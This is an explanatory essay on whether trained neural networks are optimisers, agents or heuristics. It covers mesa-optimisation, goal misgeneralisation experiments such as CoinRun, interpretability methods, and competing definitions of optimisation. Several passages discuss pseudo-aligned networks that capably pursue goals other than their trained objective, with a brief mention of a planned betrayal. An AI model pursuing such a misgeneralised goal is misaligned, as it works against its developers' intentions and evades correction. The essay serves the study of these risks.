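# How to tell whether a trained neural network is an agent, an optimiser or a set of heuristics

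## Learned optimisers and why their internals matter

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers choose a task, a measure of success and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the network scores well. Nobody writes the method that the trained network uses. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe this method as a learned algorithm that transforms data in a series of steps, and note that developers almost never understand it.

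Some trained networks behave as though they were pursuing a goal. They reach the end of a maze, or win at chess, from positions that never came up in training. A network that behaves this way may be pursuing a goal, running an optimisation procedure without pursuing anything in the world, or applying learned rules that happen to work. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the word "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The training procedure that produces the network is the base optimiser. They worried that a mesa-optimiser might optimise for something other than the measure its developers trained it on.

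### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The usual base optimiser is gradient descent. Let $f_\theta(x)$ stand for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Developers define a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that is high when the outputs on the training examples are poor, and gradient descent lowers it by many small steps of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

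where $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In its plain form the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training examples. If two networks give the same output on every one of those examples, they have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them, and the loss offers no ground for selecting one over the other. They may still disagree on any input that training left out.

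Other pressures also make some algorithms more likely than others. Hubinger and colleagues list penalties on the weights, the limits of the architecture and neural networks' general bias towards simple functions. But no one can tell from these pressures which algorithm a particular training run produces.

The gap shows when researchers repeat a training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of this last stage of training. On test sentences similar to the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.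 According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the failures treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words.

That is still evidence from behaviour, only on a second test. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied the networks' internals. They trained 278 small networks, differing only in random seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without supplying the coordinates. All the networks finished with a loss within a 5% band. Yang and Park then taught each one a new task about angles between cities, using only groups of cities from the same part of the world, and tested it on mixed groups. Accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Next they used one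 of the best networks as a teacher for two poor ones. Training the poor networks to match the teacher's outputs left their accuracy on mixed groups at about 0.07, while training them to match its internal states raised it to 0.28 and 0.27. So a network's internals determined how it would generalise, and copying the teacher's visible behaviour did not transfer its ability to generalise. The result concerns how networks arrange what they know about cities, in what Yang and Park call a small synthetic domain, though they repeated the copying experiment in two real language models. None of these networks needs to search for anything or have a goal for the result to hold.

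### Optimised to do, and optimising for

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They distinguish what a system is optimised to do, its purpose, from what it optimises for, if anything. They use the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle well because a designer looked through possible caps for one that would, though the cap itself runs no procedure. Every trained network has a purpose in this sense, but on their account an image classifier generally isn't an optimiser.

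The distinction yields three objectives.

The *base objective* is the criterion by which the base optimiser selects weights, and developers specify it explicitly. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards, it is usually the total reward the network collects on average.

The *mesa-objective* is the criterion a mesa-optimiser uses to choose among options. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training, and nobody specifies it directly. A network that does no optimising has no mesa-objective. Once training ends, the base objective is no longer used, and a mesa-optimiser chooses its output by the mesa-objective alone.

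A system's *behavioural objective* is the objective it appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. More formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to a reward those actions would maximise, would recover. Anything has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a brick, because one can always assign a score of 1 for doing exactly what the thing does and 0 for anything else, but an objective built this way is useless for prediction.

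The standard illustration is evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring but produced creatures that care about food, love and curiosity. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses contraception to show that what humans want can differ from what evolution selected them for. It adds that the same difference could arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. Hubinger and colleagues use the analogy but warn that it will not hold up under intense scrutiny.

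### The red-door maze

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes. Its base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors are red, and nothing else is. A second objective, $O_{\text{alt}}$, gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The mazes are then changed so that the doors are blue and some other objects are red.

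| What the agent reaches | Where it occurs | $O_{\text{base}}$ | $O_{\text{alt}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | Training mazes | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door | New mazes | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that is not a door | New mazes | 0 | 1 |

In training, the two columns agree on everything the agent can reach, so no amount of reward data from those mazes could distinguish them. In the new mazes, they disagree completely. An agent with $O_{\text{base}}$ as its mesa-objective heads for the blue door, and Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. An agent with $O_{\text{alt}}$ heads just as skilfully for the red object, which makes it pseudo-aligned. An agent might also wander and reach neither.

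Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a real version of the maze thought experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, it went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Their best-known experiment used the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, often skipping the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting.

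The maze agent may not have acquired the goal of reaching yellow things. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. An agent receives its picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. Given a choice between the yellow gem and a red line, most agents took the gem, as before. When the line was green, many took the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed and most remained competent. The behavioural objective of reaching yellow things therefore fits the first test but not the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek infer that an agent learns to detect its target mainly through one colour channel, and that which channel is arbitrary. This explanation fits the results imperfectly, because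 preference between a green and a red line explains only about 56% of the variation in preference between the gem and the red line.

Neither experiment shows whether the agents were optimisers. Langosco and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if its path is more probable for something that maximises a reward than for a fixed policy. This tests only behaviour, so a network of well-tuned rules could pass.

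### Three verdicts on a trained network

A *heuristic system* maps situations to outputs by learned rules, without generating and comparing options. Someone playing tic-tac-toe from a card of instructions works this way: complete a row if possible, otherwise block the opponent's row, otherwise take the centre. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in that game, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, so training need not produce anything more elaborate. Sharkey and colleagues cite real image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

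A *non-agentic optimiser* optimises some quantity but does not choose actions for their effects on the world. For example, a car's route planner compares many routes by travel time and displays the quickest, but whether anybody arrives does not affect its choice.

A *goal-directed agent* chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to have. One example is a taxi driver who finds the road to her passenger's station closed and turns round to try the bridge. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) define a close equivalent for networks, "planning towards internally-represented goals", as consistently selecting behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They argue that a network can do this without a separate planning module if it has learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its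 weights and activations. They leave open how far existing networks do so.

A mesa-optimiser can therefore be an agent or a non-agentic optimiser. A network can also fall into more than one category. For example, it could apply rules to most positions and search in a few.

Whether a network searches or follows heuristics matters first for predicting its behaviour in new situations. If an unfamiliar wall stands between the maze agent and a red object, a network that runs on a rule such as "step towards red" will push against the wall. A network that compares routes by where they lead will go round it, because search can work out a good action for a case that training never covered. The two networks have the same behavioural objective in the old mazes, but a wrong objective would be more dangerous in the one that searches. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence causes only accidents,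 whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

A network's internals also matter for choosing a remedy when it fails. Ngo and colleagues consider a network that plans with two learned parts: a transition model, which predicts how actions change the state of the environment, and a reward model, which scores the predicted states. If the network fails in a new setting because the transition model is wrong, more training on how the environment works should help. If the reward model is biased, the same training can make matters worse, because the network then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Data that separates the candidate objectives would help instead. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. To choose such data, someone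 must first guess which two objectives the original training failed to separate.

### Tools for looking inside

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Their paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks.

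*Activations* are the numbers that a network's units compute from a given input, so they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A *feature* is a property that the network encodes in its activations, such as the presence of a curve in an image. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A *circuit* is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out a task, so a correct description of a circuit shows how the network computes an answer.

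Such a description is hard to get right even for tiny networks. Two teams that could inspect every weight disagreed about whether two networks do the same thing. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks that add numbers modulo 59, the way hours add modulo 12 on a clock face. They reported two algorithms. In one, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. In the other, it averages two points on a circle and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Changing the architecture's attention mechanism, which mixes information from different parts of the input, switched networks from one algorithm to the other. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the same architectures by analysing whole groups of neurons together, and concluded that both implement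 the same algorithm. Their conclusion is better supported because their study covers hundreds of circuits.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. If a probe can read the position of the nearest red object from the maze agent's activations, then the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The object's position is already in the input image, and traces of it can survive through many layers without affecting the agent's moves. Sharkey and colleagues therefore describe probes as detecting correlations rather than causal variables.

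To learn whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to interfere:

- *Ablation* removes a component or direction, for example by setting it to zero. If the agent then loses its way to red objects, the network probably needed what was there. If nothing changes, the part may be idle, or other parts may have made up for the loss, which researchers call the hydra effect.
- *Activation patching* replaces activations with those from another input. Take a maze with the red object on the left, copy the relevant activations into a run where it is on the right, and see whether the agent now turns left. If it does, those activations carry information that drives the move.
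- *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. Success shows that the direction can change what the network does, which is less than showing that the network relies on it in ordinary operation.

All three can mislead by putting a network into internal states that no real input would produce. Barez and colleagues add that an analysis may trace one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and that an intervention which works in one setting may fail in another.

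Even solid evidence that a network uses a piece of information does not settle whether the network is an optimiser or a set of heuristics. Suppose patching shows that the maze agent's moves depend on the position of the nearest red object. A rule that turns the agent towards red would produce this dependence, and so would a planner that compares routes by whether they end at something red. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to check whether the network represents several routes and whether anything in it compares them.

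## Optimisation defined as internal search

The definition of an optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues give, internal search for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective, has four parts. The *search space* $X$ is the set of options, which can be outputs, plans, policies or anything similar. The *objective* $U$ is a function that gives each option a score, and the system has to hold it somewhere inside. *Evaluation* works out $U(x)$, or an estimate of it, for particular options. *Selection* lets those scores decide what comes out. In the simplest case, a system that considers a set of candidates $C \subseteq X$ returns

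$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in C} U(x),$$

the candidate with the highest score. Usually $C$ is far smaller than $X$, and many systems work in rounds, using the scores from one round to choose the candidates for the next.

The formula specifies only the output. A program could return the correct $x^*$ every time by looking it up in a stored table, without considering any alternatives. Like a bottle cap, such a program would not be an optimiser. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs.

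Someone who finds the quantity that a network's internal search uses to score options, but not whether the search picks the highest or lowest score, could get the network's goal backwards. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Evan Hubinger on the podcast AXRP in 2021, described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" returns the path with the lowest value. The program therefore finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest the longest. Hubinger replied that its real objective is the negative of the labelled one, since $\arg\min_x U(x) = \arg\max_x \left(-U(x)\right)$.

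### Hard cases

Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, doesn't meet this definition because it never evaluates candidate solutions. Given $x + y = 5$ and $x - y = 1$, it subtracts the second equation from the first to get $2y = 4$, so $y = 2$ and $x = 3$. It works in the same way on systems of any size. You could describe its answer here as the pair of numbers with the smallest error, but the method doesn't find that answer by trying out pairs. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) treats search as a matter of degree: the more candidates a process evaluates before returning one, the more search-like it is. It places Gauss–Jordan elimination at the least search-like end of that scale.

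A\* search, a classic method for finding the shortest route through a road network, is close to the opposite end. For each place $n$ it has reached, the program adds the distance travelled so far, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the distance remaining, $h(n)$, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. It then extends the route with the lowest total, $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$. Nearly everyone would call this search, but the candidates are partial routes. John Wentworth, in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), points out that a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento and Portland, and uses the estimate to decide which to pursue, rather than generating many complete routes and comparing them.

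So partial plans have to count as options. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) suggest that a system might also search over constraints. For example, a chess player may look for the threats that any good move must deal with before looking for moves. They also note that the objective takes different forms even in handwritten programs. In A\*, it is a location on the map. In Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible continuations, it is a function that evaluates positions.

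An attention layer seems at first to have all four parts. Such a layer, which lets a language model bring together information from different positions in a text, computes a score $s_i$ for each position $i$, turns the scores into weights and returns a weighted average of the values $v_i$ stored there:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* grants that an attention layer might technically meet the definition, because it scans many inputs and reweighs them, but calls this an unhelpful way to think about these networks. A better reason to exclude the layer is that it normally ranks pieces of information by relevance, rather than ranking possible outputs or plans. However, that reason depends on what the activations represent, which nobody can tell from the formula for attention. If earlier layers had stored a candidate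 move at each position, and the attention scores measured how good the moves were, the same arithmetic could carry out the selection step of a real search.

An ordinary thermostat has an explicit target, say 20 degrees, but it doesn't evaluate its options. It checks whether the room is below 20 degrees and, if so, a fixed rule turns the heating on. Rubi Hudson, in *searching for searching for search* (2024), observes that one could even describe this as searching over two options, "up" and "down". A thermostat that predicted the temperature an hour ahead under each setting and picked the setting that ended closer to 20 would count as an optimiser under this definition, even though the two thermostats might heat a house in much the same way. When Filan raised the thermostat on AXRP, Hubinger called it "a little bit of an edge case" and then tentatively accepted it as a system with a behavioural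 objective but no mesa-objective.

TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning network, is a clearer case because it estimates how much future reward each available action will bring partly by running a tree search over internal representations of future states. Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimiser by design. Its designers built the tree into the network, so they know where the search happens. Hubinger and colleagues think an ordinary network could learn a similar algorithm by itself if it is expressive enough. That search would be harder to find, because its candidates and scores could be anywhere in the activations and in any format.

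### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that the definition covers selection but not control, though people call both optimisation. A selection process can try any option in its search space, get feedback on how good it is and then try another, and only the final choice matters. His main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a solution and scores it. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to steer along a single path, and every adjustment affects where it can go next.

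The difference shows up when one tries to measure how strongly a system optimises. Demski starts from a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: ask how small a target the system hits within the space of possibilities. If only a fraction $p$ of the options are as good as the one the system found, it has done

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits of optimisation. Picking the best of 1,024 options scores 10 bits. This works for selection because the options and the objective are given, and one can compare the result with a random choice. The missile flies only one path. To calculate $p$, somebody has to decide which other paths it could have flown, how likely each was and what counts as a good outcome, and different people may reasonably decide differently.

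Demski tried several ways of making the distinction exact, and none quite worked. One was that selection needs perfect feedback on each option, but gradient descent selects with feedback that is usually noisy, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Another was that in selection, one choice never affects the value of later ones. This is also true of a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds, which Demski considers control because each pull wins or loses real money. The version he liked best was that only the end result matters in selection, while each step counts in control. However, he is sure that natural selection belongs with selection, and each step seems to count there too. He ends up suggesting that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused.

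A chess program shows why one system may need both analyses. It is a controller because every move is final, but it is also a selector because it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski regards putting a search inside a controller as the best known way to build a very powerful one. The program succeeds as a selector if it finds the options that score highest in its own model, and as a controller if it achieves its goal in the world. A route planner with an old map can succeed as a selector by finding the quickest route on the map, but fail as a controller because the route crosses a bridge that has since closed.

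The definition therefore excludes systems that exert control without an internal search. Demski gives plants as an example of controllers much more capable than a thermostat. They achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, with no target written down anywhere obvious. Demski is not sure how real guided missiles work, but one could track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. Such a missile would represent an objective and work out how to achieve it, but it would have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it would not compare possible courses.

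This gap matters for AI safety because a network that steers without searching could push hard towards the wrong outcome. Demski guesses that it would be less likely to do so through an explicitly planned betrayal, but nobody understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident.

### Humans, and the charge that the definition is too narrow

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their example of evolved mesa-optimisers. Matthew Barnett replied, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), that humans clearly don't meet the definition. He argued that most human optimisation is implicit. People usually consider three or four alternatives at most when deciding what to do next, so their choice depends mostly on the heuristics that suggest those alternatives. He also saw little reason to think that the brain evaluates even these few with an explicit objective function.

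Filan put a similar worry to Hubinger on AXRP. Filan said that he jumps when he hears a loud noise, turns up to an interview because it is in his calendar, and cooks when he is hungry. None of this looks like a search through all possible plans for the one that best serves some grand objective. Hubinger answered that searching before every movement would be hopelessly inefficient. He said a person can act on habits most of the time and occasionally revise them by careful planning, and he thinks people clearly do at least some searching. He accepted that humans are "relatively non-central" examples of optimisers.

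Filan then asked whether someone who plans to play a game of Go, and plans moves during the game, contains an optimiser inside an optimiser. Hubinger said probably not, because the person probably uses the same mental machinery for both. The person would then contain one optimiser that pursues different objectives at different times. Someone who finds what a system is optimising for at one moment may therefore still not know what it will optimise for next.

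A commenter on Barnett's post defended the example of humans with a story about three prisoners. Alice spends every waking moment trying to escape. Carol reads, exercises and chats, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape by watching the guards and thinking hard in his cell. Bob's personality is like Carol's, but a prison architect has to treat him like Alice. The commenter concluded that a system is worth worrying about if explicit optimisation for a bad goal explains even a modest part of its behaviour.

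This deals with half of Barnett's objection. Bob certainly searches, since he thinks up escape plans and rejects the poor ones. It is less clear whether his brain contains anything like $U$. Barnett takes "explicit" to mean that one could easily extract the objective, and he doubts that anyone could extract a coherent one from a human brain. Another commenter asked why an objective encoded in the connections of a neural network should not count as explicit. The definition does not answer this, though the answer could determine whether an artificial network counts as an optimiser.

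Barnett's other complaint was that a network can capably do the wrong thing without any search, so the definition misses some of the failures it was meant to explain. In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished three versions of the worry. In the broadest, a network generalises badly in some way. In the narrowest, it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and objective. Shah worried about the version in between, where it makes sense to describe the network as pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on, whatever is inside it. He feared that readers of the original paper would guard only against the narrowest version.

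Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, largely agreed. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the criterion that selected it. He regretted that the term "mesa-optimiser" had combined the two claims. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who believes the narrow account may try to make a network safe by reading the objective out of it. Barnett pointed out that this will be very difficult if the network has no explicit objective.

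### Hubinger's case for looking at the mechanism

Hubinger argues on AXRP that behavioural definitions make it very hard to work out how likely training is to produce an optimiser, though he does not claim that they are wrong. Training loss alone cannot be used to tell apart networks that behave alike on the training data, so the likelihood depends on other tendencies of the training process, such as its bias towards simple functions. Judging whether those tendencies favour optimisers means knowing how simple an optimiser is, which requires a description of its internals.

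Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, and that people know much more about how networks behave than about their internals. It might therefore be easier to predict that training will produce something that behaves like an optimiser. Hubinger agreed with the premise, and even called the field's focus on behaviour a problem, but he wanted to know how a network will generalise beyond the training data.

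This is a good argument for defining optimisers by some internal mechanism, but a much weaker one for choosing search as that mechanism. One could also define the missile's kind of control mechanically, as a stored target, a model of the world and a rule that connects them, and then ask how simple that is. Hubinger singles out search because it generalises well and is relatively simple, and because a criterion used to sift a large space of options strongly influences the result. He concedes that the definition may not cover every kind of network worth worrying about.

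The definition is also hard to apply. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the original paper on when training might produce optimisers, acknowledges that it is hard to judge whether a particular model is an optimiser, because there is "no general and precise definition" of one and because people can read so little from a network's internals. In the 2021 interview, Hubinger said he had no idea how many trained networks were mesa-optimisers, but guessed that most were not.

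### General-purpose search

Wentworth keeps the word "search" but defines it by its inputs and outputs. For him, a general-purpose search process takes in any of a fairly broad range of problems or goals and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It may or may not evaluate candidates along the way. The definition uses evaluation only to test whether the search is working, by checking the plan against the goal.

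He wanted a definition that fits the way people plan. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store narrows the options step by step. She may reason that there are shops everywhere, so she can choose one later, but her week is busy, so she needs to find a free slot first. Frozen food has to go straight home, which suggests shopping at the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans at once, so she never has to compare even two complete plans.

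One technique, which Wentworth calls problem relaxation, is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains and use the solution to guide work on the full one. In a maze, the shortest path ignoring the walls is a straight line, and its length helps the planner choose which corridors to try first. The technique works for many goals, so a system can be general without learning new tricks for every task. A planner can also break a problem into smaller ones and run the same search process on each with a new goal. This works only if the goal is an input that can change, a property Wentworth calls retargetability.

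Vendrov objected that the description fits any optimisation process, including Gauss–Jordan elimination, and another commenter thought it also covered lookup tables. Wentworth answered that the description excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That helps to rule out lookup tables, at least in practice. In a town with 1,000 road junctions, a table would need an entry for each of the 999,000 possible trips between different junctions, while A\* needs only the map. The answer helps less with Gauss–Jordan elimination, which handles every system of linear equations that has a single solution, because those systems could be counted as either a broad range of problems or a single type.

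The two definitions differ most on human problem-solving. Wentworth treats it as the model of general-purpose search. Vendrov thinks people typically evaluate a few dozen possibilities at most and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest, which he calls "not very search-like".

This affects their argument about whether training will produce search at all. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour compact algorithms, and a program that looks for good moves can be much shorter than a list of good moves. Vendrov replies that a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and that trying out candidates uses up computation that could have gone to better rules. His argument is strong against a process that has to run through thousands of options, but weaker against the process Wentworth expects, a planner that solves a few well-chosen subproblems. Vendrov and Wentworth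 could both be right, because they use "search" to mean different processes.

Widening the definition to suit everyone makes it less useful. Hudson tried to write one that covered searches over actions, outcomes and intermediate points, with any method of updating the options, but concluded that "it's useless". It was too broad to help anyone work out what to look for in a network.

### Whether search brings a coherent objective

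In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they are ultimately worried about systems that optimise towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches has enough structure to have coherent objectives. They consider this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

A search can lack a coherent objective. Hudson's list of steps that a search might include has one in which options are compared without being scored, in a way that need not be consistent overall. Suppose a route planner prefers route A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is prettier and C to A because it has no tolls. It generates options, compares them and picks one, but its choice depends on the order in which it compares them. No objective $U$ could reproduce these preferences, because $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$ is impossible. The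 planner strictly fails the definition because it has no objective, but anyone who found these comparisons inside a network would be tempted to call them a search and look for its objective. Hudson suspects that many learned searches may be like this, in which case finding one could reveal little about the network's goals.

Demski's missile suggests that search is not necessary. The missile has a very clear objective, but it calculates its course without considering alternatives.

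## Optimisation defined as robust movement towards a target

Demski's missile gets back on course after a gust of wind, and an observer can see this without knowing how the missile calculates. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition of optimisation on this kind of recovery. It defines an *optimising system* as a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad set of configurations to a small one, even when disturbed on the way. The definition doesn't require any part of the system to compare options.

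One of his examples is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and good reasons to follow it. Left alone, they build the house. If someone removes a wall overnight, the crew replaces it the next day. The *configuration space* is every possible arrangement of what is in the chamber. The *basin of attraction* is the set of arrangements from which the crew will finish the house, those with living builders and usable materials. The *target configuration set* contains the arrangements that include the finished house. It is far smaller than the basin, because the same planks can lie around in many more ways than they can form that house. A disturbance that kills the crew takes the system out of the basin, so the house doesn't get built.

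Flint gives the definition in words, but one can write a strict version in symbols. Let $s_t$ be the configuration at time $t$, $B$ the basin and $T$ the target set, with $T$ a small part of $B$. Then

$$s_0 \in B \;\Rightarrow\; s_t \in T \text{ for all sufficiently large } t,$$

and the same holds if a disturbance at any moment replaces $s_t$ with another member of $B$. Flint's own wording is looser, since he asks only for a tendency to move towards $T$.

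He also gives no figure for how small $T$ must be. His test case is the universe, which drifts towards maximum disorder. Nearly all its possible configurations are highly disordered, so the target set fills almost the whole basin. Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimising system, or is an extremely weak one.

### A program that finds a square root

Flint's main computing example finds $\sqrt{2}$ by gradient descent, applied here to a single number instead of a network's weights. The program looks for the $x$ that makes $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible. It starts from an estimate of 1 and repeatedly moves against the slope, $4x(x^2-2)$, with a step size of 0.001:

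$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2-2).$$

At $x = 1$ the slope is $-4$, so the next estimate is 1.004. After well over a thousand steps the estimate settles at about 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 halfway through the run, the slope there is 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimate then falls back to the root. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable while they were running.

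Flint writes that the first estimate "can be any number whatsoever". For this program that isn't true:

| Starting estimate | After one step | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 3 | 2.916 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| −0.5 | −0.5035 | $-\sqrt{2}$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | −0.256 | $-\sqrt{2}$ |
| 22 | −20.416 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 23 | −25.484 | Nowhere: the estimates grow without limit |

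Starting points from just above 0 up to about 15.87 lead to the positive root. From 16, the first step is so long that the estimate jumps past zero and ends at the negative root. At 0 the slope is zero, which satisfies the program's stopping rule, so the estimate never moves. Beyond $\sqrt{502}$, or about 22.4, each step lands further from zero than the one before. This limit equals $\sqrt{2 + 1/(2\eta)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so a step size ten times smaller would raise it to about 70.7.

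The program still qualifies as an optimising system, with a large basin and a tiny target set. But knowing that it runs gradient descent is not enough to determine how far the basin extends, which has to be measured or calculated for the particular step size. The basin also depends on the choice of target. The point −0.5 lies inside the basin if the target is any lowest point of $(x^2-2)^2$, because both square roots of two are lowest points, but outside it if the target is only the positive root.

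Even around the positive root, the target is a tiny range of values rather than a single point. The program stops once the slope is smaller than $10^{-8}$, which leaves the estimate roughly $6 \times 10^{-10}$ away from the root. An undisturbed run from 1 stops just below the root, and a run that someone has reset to 3 stops just above it. Flint's claim that the two outputs would be identical to the last bit is true only if the program keeps running after it meets this stopping condition.

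### Balls, trees and bottle caps

A ball in a valley is an optimising system too. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a push. But it would still reach the bottom under few other changes, since a cube would not roll and a barrier halfway down would stop the ball. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so together they reach the same target despite many more kinds of disturbance. Flint treats the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

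His tree grows in a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms in the cube is a haze of gas. If an arrangement contains a viable tree, even a seed, the system moves towards one with a fully grown tree. If someone moves the soil, strips leaves or cuts off a branch, the tree will end up a different shape but still reach full size. It can even sprout again after someone cuts it down at the base.

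Flint excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table because moving one of them changes the arrangement in which they come to rest. This is a poor reason, since a tree that loses a branch also ends up in a different arrangement. Flint counts the tree as an optimising system because its target set includes every fully grown shape. One could equally give the balls a target set that includes every arrangement in which they are all still. Friction brings them to rest whether or not anyone moves a ball, and those arrangements are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of position and speed. The billiard table fails only if the target is one particular resting arrangement, and Flint gives no rule for choosing between these targets.

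The same problem affects his satellite example. He excludes the satellite because a push leaves it in a new orbit, but drag from the thin air slowly brings down a satellite in low orbit. If the target is "wreckage on the ground", that satellite behaves much like the ball in the valley.

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Filan argues against a different kind of definition, under which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. His counterexample, which he credits to Demski, is a bottle cap. Far more water stays in the bottle with the cap than without it, so the cap would count as an optimiser of the amount of water in the bottle.

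Flint gives two reasons why the capped bottle is not an optimising system. First, the water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Second, a molecule placed outside would not go back in. The second reason matters more, because the first depends on Flint's choice to define the basin so narrowly. If the basin includes water outside the bottle, a bottle with an ordinary cap still does not qualify, but one with an imaginary cap that let molecules in but not out would.

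Requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin also excludes some systems that seem to have a goal. For example, a machine might guard a chess position by blocking every hand that reaches for the pieces, but do nothing once a piece has moved. Its basin and its target set are the same, so the definition excludes it, as it does the bottle cap.

### Three measures and the missing optimiser

Flint describes optimising systems by three properties that come in degrees.

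*Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination after someone moves it to another part of the road, but probably not after someone scrambles the memory that holds its code.

*Duality* is how far one can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it optimises. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but Flint thinks it is impossible to separate a tree in this way. Natural selection produced the tree but doesn't drive its growth. The DNA is a more plausible candidate for the optimiser, but every cell has its own copy, and the DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree.

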